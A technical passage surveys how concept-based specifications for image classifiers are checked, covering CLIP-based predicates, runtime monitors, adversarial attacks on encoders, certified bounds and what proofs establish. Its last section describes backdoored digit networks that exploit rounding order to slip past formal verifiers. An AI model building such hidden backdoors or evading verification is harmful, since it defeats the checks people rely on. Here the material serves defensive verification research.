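The ResNet18 in the case study classifies 96.73% of the RIVAL10 test images correctly. Mangal and colleagues checked rules of the form "if truck, then wheels > ears" for trucks and cars, using only strength predicates that were true of more than 95% of the training images. SCIP, a general optimisation program, solved each problem within a few seconds.

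They drew the boxes around the embeddings of real photographs, using the smallest and largest values of each feature as the limits. In the first method, they drew one box per class around all the images that ResNet18 assigned to that class. In the second, they included only the images it assigned correctly. In the third, they divided the images of a class into groups and drew a box around each group, which gave 11 boxes for trucks and 10 for cars.

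The groups come from a method in *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025), which describes a tool for finding rules inside a network. The tool trains a decision tree to predict the network's answer from the neurons' values at one layer. Each path through the tree is a list of conditions, such as "neuron 3 is above 0.7 and neuron 8 is below 2". Images that follow the same path to the answer "truck" form a group. The idea is that a network may recognise trucks in several ways, each involving different concepts.

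The worst violations were smaller for correctly classified images than for all images, and smaller again for the groups. A box drawn around only some of the images lies inside the original box, so the maximum violation in it can't be larger. The violations would therefore have shrunk or stayed the same even if the images had been chosen at random, though Mangal and colleagues see the decrease as a sign that the tighter regions capture correct behaviour more precisely.

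Mangal and colleagues also compare rules by the size of their violations. For trucks, "rectangular > patterned" had the smallest violation, while "wheels > coloured eyes" had a large one. They conclude that the first rule is likely to hold when the network predicts "truck" and the second is less likely to. However, the solver measures only the worst point in the box, not how often a rule fails. Both rules were true of more than 95% of the training images.

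No rule was violated in two of the truck boxes and one of the car boxes. Each of these boxes contained a single embedding, because the lower and upper limits were equal for every feature. A proof over one embedding establishes no more than running the network on one photograph and comparing the concept strengths.

When Prophecy tries to prove its own rules, it can also end up with a proof that covers only a single input. It first attempts a proof for a whole box. If that fails or takes too long, it fixes the layer's values to those of one example, and then the input as well. Gopinath and colleagues point out that the last step always succeeds, so the procedure always ends. A report of a successful proof is therefore informative only if it gives the size of the region covered.

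Individual rules may have held in larger boxes for ResNet18, since Mangal and colleagues write that each box seemed to satisfy a different set of rules. They don't report how many rules held or how many images those boxes contained. They conclude that the properties hold only in small regions, much like proofs of local robustness.

### Counterexamples for every CLIP rule

CLIP needs no affine map, and its choice between class captions also gives linear constraints. Mangal and colleagues tested the 37 truck rules and 32 car rules that had passed the 95% threshold.

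This time, they computed the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each feature over a class's training images, and let the feature vary between μ − γσ and μ + γσ. They tried γ = 0.25, 1 and 2. The solver found a counterexample to every rule in every box. The violations were around 0.3 for the smallest boxes and about 6 for the largest. Two cosines can differ by at most 2, so a violation of 6 also reflects the length of the embeddings.

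A smaller box would probably have allowed proofs. As the box shrinks, the largest violation in a linear program like this one falls at least as fast as the straight line through its values at two larger box sizes. The line through 0.3 at γ = 0.25 and 6 at γ = 2 reaches zero at γ ≈ 0.16, so a rule with these typical values should hold in boxes smaller than that.

But such a proof might cover no photographs, because all 512 features of an image have to stay within their limits at once. If the features were independent and normally distributed, an image would have a chance of about 1 in 10³⁶¹ of falling inside the box for γ = 0.25, and only about 4 in 100 billion even for γ = 2. Real features are correlated, which raises these chances, perhaps by a lot. It would still be worth counting how many training images fall inside each box, which Mangal and colleagues don't report.

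The paper's evidence that the boxes represent real images comes from an image generator guided by CLIP. Given the mean embedding for cars, the generator produced imperfect pictures with recognisable car features. This supports the choice of the box's centre, but the solver's counterexamples lie away from it.

### What a box includes and what it leaves out

A box around the data also contains combinations of feature values that never occur together. With 512 features, the box has 2⁵¹² corners (about 10¹⁵⁴), and at most a few thousand photographs determined their positions.

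Linear programming makes this worse because it finds extreme points. Apart from the box, the ResNet18 problem has only nine conditions on *w*, one for each class that "truck" has to beat, so there is always a worst violation in which at least 503 of the 512 features are exactly at their smallest or largest recorded value. An ordinary photograph is unlikely to have such an embedding. Mangal and colleagues found that violations were often due to noise in the input scope rather than a real problem.

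Extra linear constraints could remove some of these points. Cheng and colleagues limited the differences between neighbouring neurons for Audi's network, and this linear program could include the same kind of limit. But there are 130,816 pairs of features to choose from, and even limits on all of them would only approximate the set of embeddings that photographs produce.

The box can also be too small, leaving out photographs that the proof then doesn't cover. Suppose someone draws it around 2,100 photographs, about as many as RIVAL10 has for training in each class. For any one feature, a new photograph from the same source has a 2 in 2,101 chance of setting a new minimum or maximum. If the features were independent, about 39% of new photographs would fall outside the range of at least one of the 512 features. Correlated features would reduce this share, but photographs from another camera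 or in other weather would probably increase it.

Widening the box to include more real images also adds vectors that no image produces, which makes a proof harder. Mangal and colleagues call it an open challenge to define an input scope that contains only realistic inputs, and suggest checking specifications while the network is in use. The concept strengths then come from an actual photograph, so it no longer matters whether an embedding is realistic.

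### Comparing each new image with a heatmap

Hu and colleagues built such a check for the same ResNet18. Their *semantic heatmap* is an 18-by-18 grid with one row and one column for each RIVAL10 concept. For a single image, a cell contains 1 if the row's concept is stronger than the column's and 0 otherwise. Apart from ties, every image has exactly 153 cells with a 1, because one concept in each pair is stronger. The grid therefore records only the order of the 18 concepts by strength.

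For a set of images, each cell contains the share of images for which the predicate is true. To detect attacks, Hu and colleagues make two such summaries for each class, one from unaltered images that ResNet18 correctly assigned to the class and one from altered images that it wrongly assigned to the class. They then set shares of at least 0.6 to 1 and smaller shares to 0.

When ResNet18 classifies a new image as a truck, the program compares the image's grid with both truck summaries. It uses intersection over union, the number of cells that are 1 in both grids divided by the number that are 1 in at least one. If the image's grid has 153 cells that are 1, a summary has 120, and they share 100, the score is 100 / (153 + 120 − 100) = 0.58. The program raises an alarm if the image is more similar to the summary of altered images than to the other summary.

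This can catch attacks that a rule such as "if truck, then wheels > ears" misses. Hu and colleagues noticed that when ResNet18 classified altered images as trucks, comparisons between other concepts, such as those relevant to animals, became more erratic. An engineer writing a specification for trucks would have no reason to include these comparisons.

Hu and colleagues built the summaries from three quarters of the test images and evaluated them on the rest. For unaltered images that were misclassified, they used summaries of correct and incorrect answers instead.

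| Problem to detect | Problem images caught | Other images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, limit on each pixel | 67.8% | 20.8% |
| FAB attack | 68.3% | 5.0% |
| FGSM attack | 74.0% | 5.7% |
| PGD, limit on total change | 9.7% | 8.3% |
| Mixture of attacks | 63.1% | 15.3% |
| Ordinary misclassifications | 16.3% | 4.9% |

FAB and FGSM are two other standard attacks. The low figure for the second version of PGD matters little, because ResNet18 still classified 96.3% of those altered images correctly. Hu and colleagues chose the cut-off of 0.6 because it gave the highest detection accuracy. They don't mention using separate images to choose it, so the figures may be slightly optimistic. The attacks also targeted only ResNet18, whereas an attacker who knew about the monitor could try to fool both.

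The result for ordinary mistakes is much weaker than suggested by the paper's summary, which gives a detection accuracy of about 80% for both kinds of problem. ResNet18 would misclassify about 33 of 1,000 unaltered images. At the rates in the table, the monitor would catch five of these mistakes and raise about 47 false alarms.

Hu and colleagues explain that they had very few mistakes from which to build the summaries, and point to better detection rates for single classes, such as 80% for trucks. But only about 40 misclassified images were left for evaluation, roughly four per class, so 80% may mean four out of five. The monitor also flagged 39% of the correct answers for trucks and 92% of those for horses. The overall detection rate of 16.3% can't be an average of the class rates, because no class had a rate below 50%. Hu and colleagues may have used one pair of summaries for all classes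 to calculate it, but they don't explain the difference.

CLIP would be a better monitor if there were enough computing power to run it. It correctly classified 145 of the 163 images that ResNet18 got wrong, so an alarm raised whenever the two models disagreed would have caught at least those 145 mistakes. Judging by CLIP's accuracy of 98.79%, there would also have been about 40 false alarms. Hu and colleagues consider CLIP too slow for this use, whereas their method adds only the affine map and some comparisons to ResNet18's computation.

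Prophecy also has a monitor, which uses neuron values without naming any concepts. It learns separate rules for correct and incorrect answers and labels each new answer "correct", "incorrect" or "uncertain". Gopinath and colleagues looked for such rules inside a larger version of CLIP, using 400 truck and car photographs that it classified correctly and 97 that it misclassified. They recorded 263,168 numbers per image at one internal layer.

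The best rules were perfectly precise on the training images but failed on new ones. The rule for incorrect answers caught 8% of the mistakes, and the rule for correct answers was right for 67.0% of the images it accepted. Judging by the published percentages, the test set had 100 correctly classified images and 49 misclassified ones, so accepting every image would have been right about as often. With so many numbers per image and so few images, a decision tree can easily find accidental patterns.

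### Ranking test images by their concepts

Later work with the affine map has moved from raising single alarms to choosing which images people should label. In *CAFD*, Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and Briand (2026) rank a large set of unlabelled images by how likely each is to reveal a fault in a network. They object that heatmaps become too large with many concepts. A grid for 18 concepts has 324 cells, but one for 1,000 would have a million, and each class needs its own summaries.

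Each concept has a *concept failure ratio*, the share of training images with that concept that the network misclassifies. If "snow" is among the ten strongest concepts in 200 training images and the network misclassifies 30 of them, the ratio for snow is 0.15. The concepts come from Visual Genome, a large collection of annotated images, so nobody has to write a list for each class.

An affine map like the one in Con_spec finds the ten strongest concepts in a new image. A logistic regression then combines the failure ratios of those concepts with other warning signs, such as the network's uncertainty and whether similar training images have the label the network predicts.

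The evaluation counts distinct faults because many misclassified images may have the same cause. A program groups failures with similar visual features and treats each group as one fault. The score is the number of faults found, divided by the number of selected images or the total number of faults, whichever is smaller. The table gives the scores when people label only 1% of the test images.

| Images | CAFD | Best other method |
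|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 0.81 | 0.76 |

CAFD also had the highest score for every larger share of images they tried, up to 12%. It is unclear how much of this is due to the concepts. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues report that the failure ratios were among the most influential inputs to the regression, but the published comparison doesn't include a version of CAFD without them. The ratios also depend on the network's mistakes on its training set, and a network that has almost memorised its training images makes few.

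Ranking the 50,000 ImageNet test images took about 14 minutes, or 17 milliseconds per image. That might be fast enough for some uses during operation, but Abbasishahkoo and colleagues designed CAFD for occasional testing.

*A Highly Efficient Diversity-based Input Selection for DNN Improvement Using VLMs* (Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and Briand, 2026) uses the same kind of map to choose images for retraining. It selects images that the network is unsure about and that together contain a wide variety of concepts. On ImageNet, retraining on these images gave an average accuracy 5.7 percentage points higher than the next best selection method. A wrongly detected concept does little harm here, because people label every selected image before the network learns from it.

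## How reliably CLIP-style embeddings report concepts

Con_spec relies on CLIP's comparison of a word with an image, and the quality of that comparison varies widely between kinds of concept.

"Vision-language model" can refer to two kinds of model. *CLIP-type encoders*, such as CLIP and Google's SigLIP, turn an image and a text into one vector each and compare the vectors. *Generative* vision-language models, such as Qwen, InternVL and Gemma, pass image features to a language model, which writes an answer. Con_spec needs the vectors of a CLIP-type encoder, so results for generative models are only indirect evidence about it.

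### Negation inside and outside the caption

To specify that no stop sign is in view, an engineer could compare the image with the caption "a road with no stop sign", or compare it with "a stop sign" and apply a logical NOT to the result.

CLIP-type encoders handle negation in captions badly. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari et al., 2025) tested them on photographs with four captions each, which differed in what they affirmed or denied. On COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with labelled objects, CLIP chose the right caption 39% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. On VOC2007, a similar collection, it was right 82% of the time when the correct caption only named things in the picture, but 3% of the time when the correct caption only said that something was absent.

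The score is so far below chance because models often ignore the word "not". Suppose a photograph shows a dog and no cat. The right caption is "This image does not include a cat", and a wrong one is "This image does not include a dog". A model that ignores "not" scores the wrong caption higher because it mentions the dog. Alhamoud and colleagues found that most models often made this mistake, and larger encoders did no better. Further training on millions of captions with negations raised CLIP's score on COCO to 54.4%, so it still chose a wrong caption almost half the time.

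Alshehri, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity Is Not Logic*, compared two ways of negating a concept. For each kind of object X, they first ranked COCO photographs by their similarity to "no X". In a random pair of photographs, one with X and one without, the one without X ranked higher only 11.2% of the time. When they instead turned the similarity to "a X" into a score *p* between 0 and 1 and ranked the photographs by 1 − *p*, the one without X ranked higher 88.7% of the time. The two figures add up to 99.9%, and they would add up to 100% if the word "no" had no effect on the ranking. Five versions of CLIP with extra training, most of it aimed at negation, ranked the photograph without X higher between 9.3% and 19.0% of the time with "no X".

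The text encoder does represent the negation. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that a linear classifier at one of the encoder's inner layers can distinguish negated captions from plain ones with at least 99% accuracy. But this information has little effect when the caption is compared with an image. Alshehri and colleagues split the vector for "no X" into a multiple of the vector for "a X" and a remainder. The remainder tended to favour the right images but was too weak to change the ranking. Amplifying it raised the score from 12% to about 66%, still well below the external NOT.

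CLIP has a similar problem with "and" and "or". An image's similarity to "A and B" follows the average of its similarities to A and to B, so a photograph with a prominent A and no B can outrank one that shows both. For "neither A nor B", photographs containing neither object never scored highest on average, whichever pair of objects was named. CLIP picked the correct caption 58.3% of the time in a test where the two captions usually named the same objects but combined them differently. Scoring each object separately and applying the logic afterwards raised this to 85.5%.

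Con_spec applies "and", "or" and "not" outside the embedding, so it avoids this failure. It is still wrong when CLIP fails to detect a concept. For example, if CLIP fails to detect a small stop sign, NOT "stop sign" evaluates to true.

Con_spec only compares strengths, so stating that wheels are absent would need a threshold. In the experiments by Alshehri and colleagues, *p* exceeds 0.5 when CLIP's cosine similarity exceeds 0.22. A threshold on cosine similarity is not a linear condition, as the previous section showed. The embeddings that count as "wheels are present" form a convex cone, which efficient solvers can handle, but the region outside it, "wheels are absent", is not convex and is therefore harder to search for a counterexample.

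Generative models also have trouble with negation. *NegVQA* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 of them on 7,379 two-choice questions and found that accuracy dropped substantially when the questions contained a negation.

### Red signs and blue cars

A rule about a red sign requires an embedding that links the colour to the sign. In 2022, Yuksekgonul and colleagues described CLIP-type encoders as treating a caption like a bag of words, an unordered set in which each word contributes separately. If a caption's vector were the sum of its words' vectors, "red sign and blue car" and "blue sign and red car" would have the same vector.

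Later tests support this description. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) reports that, on three sets of computer-generated images, CLIP scored the correct caption above one with the colours or other attributes swapped only 50% to 56% of the time, which is close to guessing. Yet linear classifiers trained on the image embeddings alone could identify which colour belonged to which object. The image embeddings therefore contain at least some of this information, but the comparison with a caption fails to use it.

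Moving the logic outside the embedding doesn't help here, because "red" and "sign" each describe the whole image. "Red and sign" is therefore true of a blue sign next to a red car. An engineer could crop the image to one object before CLIP encodes it, or run a detector at every position, as Schwalbe and colleagues did for body parts. But then the specification also depends on a method for finding the object.

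Generative models keep more information about where things are, because they receive many vectors per image, but they still confuse objects that share features. Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, studied mid-sized versions of Qwen, InternVL and Gemma. They averaged the models' internal activations over images of single objects to get one vector for each of 36 combinations, such as "red square". Vectors for objects of the same colour or shape overlapped. This overlap lets a model apply "red" to any shape, but it also makes a red square harder to distinguish from a red circle.

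They then showed the models pictures with 2 to 40 coloured shapes and asked, for example, whether a purple heart was present. Accuracy fell as the similarity between the target and the other shape most like it increased, with correlations between −0.90 and −0.97 when the target was present and between −0.69 and −0.88 when it was absent. Similar shapes made the models miss targets that were there and report ones that were not. The correlations use average accuracy over groups of pictures, so similarity would predict the answer for a single picture less well.

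A model may make little use of what a concept detector trained on labelled examples has found, as with the detectors added to trained networks. Savietto and colleagues replaced one colour's vector with another's inside the model and asked for the colour of an object in a real photograph. The answer changed as intended in 85% to 96% of cases with averaged vectors, but with vectors from trained classifiers it did so in 61.1% of cases for InternVL and only 3.7% for Qwen and Gemma.

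### Fine distinctions and counts

CLIP is less accurate when the classes look alike. *Adversarial Robustification via Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that its accuracy without further training is 52.7% on photographs of car models and 37.8% on textures. Both figures are far above guessing, but too low for a specification that has to distinguish one van from another. The texture result casts some doubt on how reliably CLIP can detect concepts such as "patterned".

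Shades of colour that share a name may also be hard to separate in CLIP. When Savietto and colleagues computed vectors for 100 hues, those that English speakers call "green" lay unusually close together. The vectors came from generative models, but those models' image encoders resemble CLIP's.

The evidence on counting here comes from generative models. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which such models struggled to tell whether two circles overlap and to count the legs of a three-legged chicken. The models can answer from prior knowledge that chickens have two legs instead of from the picture. Specifications most need to be dependable in unusual cases like this.

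Con_spec cannot count objects, so "at least two pedestrians" would have to be written into a caption. The number might have as little effect there as "no" does, but this is a guess, since Alshehri and colleagues leave counting to future work.

### How attacks move the embeddings

Small changes to an image can make CLIP's embedding useless for classification. Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, attacked images by changing each pixel value by at most 2/255 and texts by changing one character. The tasks were to classify ImageNet images and to sort news items by topic. The table gives the accuracy of one large version of CLIP with ordinary and robust encoders.

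| Encoders | Images | Images, attacked | News | News, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.4% | 0.0% | 74.4% | 44.7% |
| Robust image encoder | 74.7% | 47.6% | 78.7% | 44.5% |
| Robust text encoder | 73.4% | 0.0% | 73.9% | 60.1% |
| Both robust | 72.6% | 46.0% | 78.0% | 63.2% |

To make an encoder robust, the researchers train it on attacked inputs, penalising the squared distance between its embedding of each attacked input and the original CLIP's embedding of the unaltered input. The new encoder can then replace the old one without changes to the rest of the system, including a specification's text directions.

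Attacks on text matter less for Con_spec because an engineer sets the words before the proof begins. Still, the results suggest that a typo in a concept's name could shift its direction. Averaging over 69 caption templates wouldn't correct this, since the typo would appear in all of them.

Attacks on images are more serious, because a proof over embeddings can't rule out that an altered picture of a horse has the embedding of a truck.

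Another defence corrects the embedding after the encoder has computed it. One version of the method in *CLIPure* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2025) makes the embedding more similar to that of the unfinished caption "a photo of a". The paper reports 72.6% accuracy on ImageNet images attacked with a limit of 4/255. As with the robust encoders, this figure comes from particular attacks, and a stronger attack could lower it.

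### Certified bounds for CLIP

CLIP's classifications can be given certified bounds through *randomised smoothing*, which classifies many copies of an image, each with random noise added, and outputs the class predicted most often. If one class is predicted often enough, no change to the image below a certain size can alter the result. *Fast Certification of Vision-Language Models Using Incremental Randomized Smoothing* (Nirala, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) adapts this technique so that a user who writes new captions can reuse much of the computation done for similar ones.

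This applies directly to Con_spec, because the predicate "wheels > ears" is a CLIP classifier with two captions. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ and "wheels" wins with probability *p* > 0.5. The smoothed predicate then stays true for every change whose total length, the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes, is below

σ · Φ⁻¹(*p*),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and *p* = 0.9, the limit is 0.32. Engineers have to estimate *p* from samples, so the guarantee holds with high confidence and not with certainty.

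*Adversarial Robustification via Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* used a limit of 0.5 on the total length of the change to an image. This covers only very small changes, since changing every value by 2/255 in a 224 by 224 pixel image with three colour channels gives a total length of about 3. Within the limit, smoothing alone raised CLIP's average accuracy under attack from 4.0% to 24.7%. The paper's method, which also removes noise with an image generator, improves on this.

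Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, certify the embedding itself, so that one guarantee can serve many tasks. Their smoothed encoder averages the embeddings of noisy copies of the image. Let *S* be (1 + *c*)/2, where *c* is the average cosine similarity between the original embedding and those of the noisy copies. If the image changes by at most ε in total length, the similarity between the original embedding and the smoothed embedding of the changed image is at least

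2Φ(Φ⁻¹(*S*) − ε/σ) − 1,

provided that Φ⁻¹(*S*) is greater than ε/σ. With *c* = 0.9, σ = 0.25 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 0.79.

That still allows the embedding to turn by up to 38 degrees. Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.27 to wheels and 0.24 to ears, and the two text directions have a similarity of 0.8 to each other. A turn of less than 3 degrees can then make ears score higher than wheels. Certifying the predicate directly makes more sense for such close comparisons.

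All these certificates are forms of local robustness, so they don't show that a concept predicate was right about the original photograph.

### Do words and images share a representation?

Some recent evidence is more favourable. Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026), in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, took the vector for a word such as "Jupiter" at one layer of the generative model Gemma 3 4B and searched for an image whose vector pointed in the same direction. They then asked GPT-5 what the image showed.

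At the first layer, GPT-5 recognised the concept in more than half of the images for animals and 70% of those for seasons. But the question named the category, and a random guess among four seasons is right a quarter of the time. When the question didn't name the category, GPT-5 reliably recognised only animals. The method can show that a word and an image match, but a failed search doesn't rule out a match.

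An engineer could check a concept in CLIP with a similar search, by generating an image that maximises the score for "wheels" relative to "ears" and looking at the result. Recognisable wheels would be encouraging, but they wouldn't show that every photograph of wheels scores high.

Gideoni and colleagues are more pessimistic. If images and texts had matching representations, two photographs would be about as similar as their captions. In one of their examples, two city scenes have a similarity of 0.96, but their captions have a similarity of only 0.44. Over many pairs, the typical mismatch between separately trained image and text encoders was 3.3 times the mismatch between two text encoders. For CLIP's encoders it was still 2.9 times, even though CLIP's training is meant to align them.

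The same measure gives 10.9 for CLIP's image encoder compared with another image encoder. This suggests that the measure partly reflects the general level of the similarities, which needn't affect whether wheels score higher than ears. The two studies can also both be right, because a word can match a recognisable image even if words and images are arranged differently overall. A strength predicate only requires the concepts it names to be ranked correctly.

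### Concept predicates that the evidence supports

The evidence that CLIP-style embeddings report concepts reliably is strongest for comparisons between common objects that look different, in unaltered photographs with one main subject. CLIP's high accuracy on the RIVAL10 photographs means that the right class almost always scored higher than the nine others.

Detecting whether an object is present in a crowded scene is harder. Alshehri and colleagues measured 88.7% accuracy on COCO using pairs of photographs, but a predicate has to judge one photograph at a time. If the scores with and without the object followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold midway between them would misjudge about 20% of the photographs with the object and 20% of those without it. For a stop sign that appears in 20 of 1,000 images, the predicate would detect it in about 16 and falsely report it in nearly 200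 others. A higher threshold would reduce the false reports but miss more signs.

Parts and materials, such as "wheels" and "metallic", need testing one by one on labelled photographs from where the network will operate. A caption is a poor definition of "red octagonal sign" or "two pedestrians". For the sign, a detector trained on labelled examples is more promising, because the image embedding seems to contain colour-object pairings that comparison with a caption misses.

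## What a proof over learned concepts establishes

A solver treats a concept detector as a fixed formula and can't check whether that formula correctly identifies the concept in the real world. This limits all the approaches described so far, although they obtain their detectors in different ways.

| Approach | What the detector reads | Who trains it | What a solver can prove | Input scope | What people can only measure |
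|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification network (NESAL) | Pixels | Anyone, ideally on separate data | A rule about the whole network | All images, or those an autoencoder reconstructs well | Errors of the detector and the autoencoder |
| Late-layer characterizer (Audi) | The driving network's own activations | Engineers, from labelled images | A rule about the last few layers | Activations within limits recorded in training | Detector errors, and how often activations leave the limits |
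| Fuzzy rules over added detectors | Hidden layers | Engineers, from labelled images | Nothing so far | Test images | Rule violations and detector errors |
| Concept bottleneck | Pixels, as part of the network | The network's developers, usually from concept labels | A rule about the head | All concept values, or all rounded ones | Errors in the concept values |
| Con_spec | The network's embedding, mapped into CLIP's space | CLIP's developers, while engineers fit the map | A rule about the head | Boxes around the embeddings of photographs | How often concept strengths come out as expected |

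*Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* calls its verification "sound only with respect to the interpretation given to the predicates" by the concept map. Every proof in the table is likewise *sound relative to the concept map*, meaning it is correct if "stop sign" means whatever the stop-sign detector computes. Conclusions about real stop signs also require measurements.

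### From the detector to real stop signs

Suppose a solver has proved that for every image in *B*, if the detector *g* outputs "yes", the network *f* decelerates. Now take a camera image that shows a real stop sign and on which *f* fails to decelerate. If the image were in *B* and *g* had output "yes", it would contradict the proof. So either *g* missed the sign or the image is outside *B*. Among images that show a stop sign, it follows that

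P(*f* fails to decelerate) ≤ P(*g* misses the sign) + P(the image is outside *B*).

If *g* misses 2% of stop signs and 1% of images with stop signs are outside *B*, *f* fails on at most 3% of images with stop signs, however much these two groups of images overlap. The true failure rate may be much lower, because *f* may decelerate for a sign that *g* misses.

If a runtime monitor detects every image outside *B* and the car then slows down by some other means, only the 2% remains in the bound. Cheng and colleagues' guarantee of 1 − γ for the motorway network covers this part, but γ is a share of all images, not just those that show a bend.

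Engineers have to estimate the miss rate from labelled images they didn't use to train or tune *g*. If *g* misses none of 3,000 independently sampled stop signs, they can conclude with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below about 0.1%. At a true rate of 0.1%, the chance of seeing no misses would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, and at higher rates it would be smaller. If *g* missed 60 of the 3,000, the observed rate would be 2% and the 95% upper limit about 2.5%.

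Such samples are hard to collect. If 2% of images contain stop signs, engineers would need about 150,000 independent images to find 3,000 signs. Showing that *g* misses fewer than one sign in a million would require testing it on about 3 million signs with no misses.

### Why not test the network directly?

A manufacturer with 3,000 labelled stop-sign images could skip the proof and run *f* on them. If *f* decelerated every time, its failure rate would be below about 0.1% with the same confidence. That result would be at least as good as the proof's and wouldn't need the extra term for images outside *B*, so a direct test seems the better choice for one finished network under ordinary conditions.

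The proof is more useful if the network keeps changing. If engineers test a hundred versions of *f* on the same 3,000 images and keep one that makes no mistakes, that version may have passed by luck, so the 95% confidence no longer applies. With a proof, they can measure *g* once and leave it unchanged. Every new version of *f* that satisfies the rule then has the same bound, however many versions failed before it.

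A proof also covers unusual images that no test set contains, provided that they are in *B* and *g* detects the sign.

### When the concept is in the conclusion

The rule "if the network outputs 'stop sign', the sign is octagonal" uses the detector's result in its conclusion. As with the concept bottlenecks, the dangerous mistake is therefore a false positive. If the detector wrongly reports an octagon, the rule can appear to hold even when the network calls a round sign a stop sign.

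Among images without an octagon, the share that the network calls stop signs is at most the detector's false-alarm rate plus the share outside *B*. If the false-alarm rate is 3% and 1% of these images fall outside *B*, the limit is 4%.

This bound is weaker than it sounds because most images show no octagon. Suppose 20 of 1,000 images show a stop sign and none of the other 980 contains an octagon. The bound allows the network to report stop signs in 39 of those 980. Even if the network recognised all 20 real signs, about two thirds of its "stop sign" answers could be wrong.

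A false alarm is harder to define for Con_spec's rule "if truck, then wheels > ears". A clear case is when the detector ranks wheels above ears for a photograph that shows ears and no wheels, and the attribute labels in RIVAL10 could be used to count such cases. But if a photograph shows both or neither, these labels don't determine which concept should be stronger.

When a rule contains several concepts or negations, an error matters only if it makes the checked rule true where the intended rule is false. For the rule "if there is no pedestrian and the light is green, drive on", these errors are detecting a pedestrian who isn't there and failing to detect a green light.

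### Vacuous proofs

A detector that never outputs "yes" makes the stop-sign rule true for every network. This shows up in the probability bound, since the detector misses 100% of stop signs and the limit on failures is therefore at least 100%. A published miss rate would have settled the doubt about the road-sign proofs of Xie and colleagues. For a concept in the conclusion, the corresponding problem is a detector that always outputs "yes", which has a false-alarm rate of 100%.

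A solver can help find vacuous proofs. Engineers can remove *f* from the problem and ask only for an image in *B* on which *g* outputs "yes". If no such image exists, the proof is vacuous. If the solver finds one, it may be noise, so a real photograph that *g* accepts is better evidence.

A proof can also establish almost nothing because *B* is too small. When a Con_spec box contains a single embedding, nearly every new photograph falls outside it, so the bound is again close to 100%.

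### Mistakes that the detector shares with the network

Suppose *B* contains 10,000 images with stop signs. The network fails to decelerate on 100 of them, and the detector misses the sign in 200. If the two kinds of mistake were unrelated, the detector would miss the sign in only about two of the 100 images where the network fails, and the other 98 or so would be counterexamples. A proof is possible only if the detector misses the sign in all 100.

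A proof for an imperfect network can therefore succeed only if the detector shares all of the network's failures in *B*. This is much more likely if the detector takes the network's own activations as input, as in the motorway proof and in Con_spec with the affine map. Xie and colleagues advise training the detector on separate data, which makes a proof harder to obtain but means the detector hides fewer of the network's failures.

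Shared mistakes don't invalidate the probability bound if people label the test images, because every sign the detector misses counts toward its measured miss rate. But if both the test labels and the detector come from CLIP, that rate can be close to zero even though both are wrong about the same images.

Leakage, or hidden information in concept neurons, can make a proof uninformative about how the head reaches its answer. It doesn't affect the bound, which depends only on whether the detector is right about the concept.

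### New conditions and deliberate attacks

The proof stays valid in any weather because it covers every image in *B*, but the measured rates apply only to the mix of weather in the test images. Suppose the detector misses 2% of signs in ordinary weather and 20% in snow, and 5% of the test images show snow. The measured miss rate is then 2.9%. For a car that spends a week in snow, the limit is 20% plus the share of images outside *B*, which may also be larger than it was in the test.

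An attacker chooses images instead of sampling them at random, so the measured rates no longer limit how often the network fails. The proof still makes the attack harder, because any image in *B* that stops the network from decelerating must also make the detector miss the sign, even if the detector isn't installed in the car.

Engineers could use this to transfer robustness from one network to another. If they certify that *g* outputs "yes" for every image within ε of a photograph, and those images are all in *B*, then *f* decelerates on every one of them. *g* may be much easier to certify than *f* because *g* can be a small network. However, a detector that reads the activations of *f* offers less protection, because an attack on the shared encoder can fool both the detector and *f*.

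### Who is wrong in a counterexample?

A counterexample, like a successful attack on a rule, doesn't show whether the network or the detector is wrong. Even if the detector is right 99.9% of the time, it may be wrong on many of the counterexamples, because the solver searches for the exceptions. If the network handled every image in *B* correctly, every counterexample to the stop-sign rule would be a detector error.

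A person can often settle the question by looking at the image, but not if the solver returns only a list of activations. Counterexamples are most useful for helping decide which real images to collect and label next.

### Exact proofs and rounded arithmetic

Like the NESAL encoding, most proofs describe a network that computes with exact real numbers, so they may not apply to the program that runs in the car. With rounding, the result of a sum can depend on the order of its terms. In double precision, a common number format, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0 because 2⁵³ + 1 rounds to 2⁵³, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1.

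Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish theoretical soundness, which concerns the exact network, from practical soundness, which concerns the deployed one. They prove that a verifier can be theoretically sound without being practically sound. Even interval arithmetic that rounds its limits outwards can miss a possible output if the computer adds the numbers in a different order.

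Real verifiers were tested on a handwritten-digit network with a hidden backdoor. One neuron computes a sum like the one above, whose result depends on the numerical precision or the order of addition. Under a chosen precision or order, the neuron makes the network give wrong answers. One such network was 98.11% accurate in single precision and 0.11% accurate in double precision. Another, running on a graphics processor, was 0.11% accurate when it processed one image at a time and 98.11% accurate when it processed ten.

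Szász and colleagues then ran eight verifiers in ten configurations on 100 test images, none of which a practically sound verifier should have certified. All ten configurations missed the backdoor that depends on precision and the hardest of three that depend on order. All ten caught the easiest order-dependent backdoor, and four caught the medium one. Three of the configurations used β-CROWN, part of the tool that won the 2026 competition. The hardest order-dependent backdoor didn't become active in any of the eight environments the researchers tried, so for that network they showed that a failure was possible but didn't observe one.

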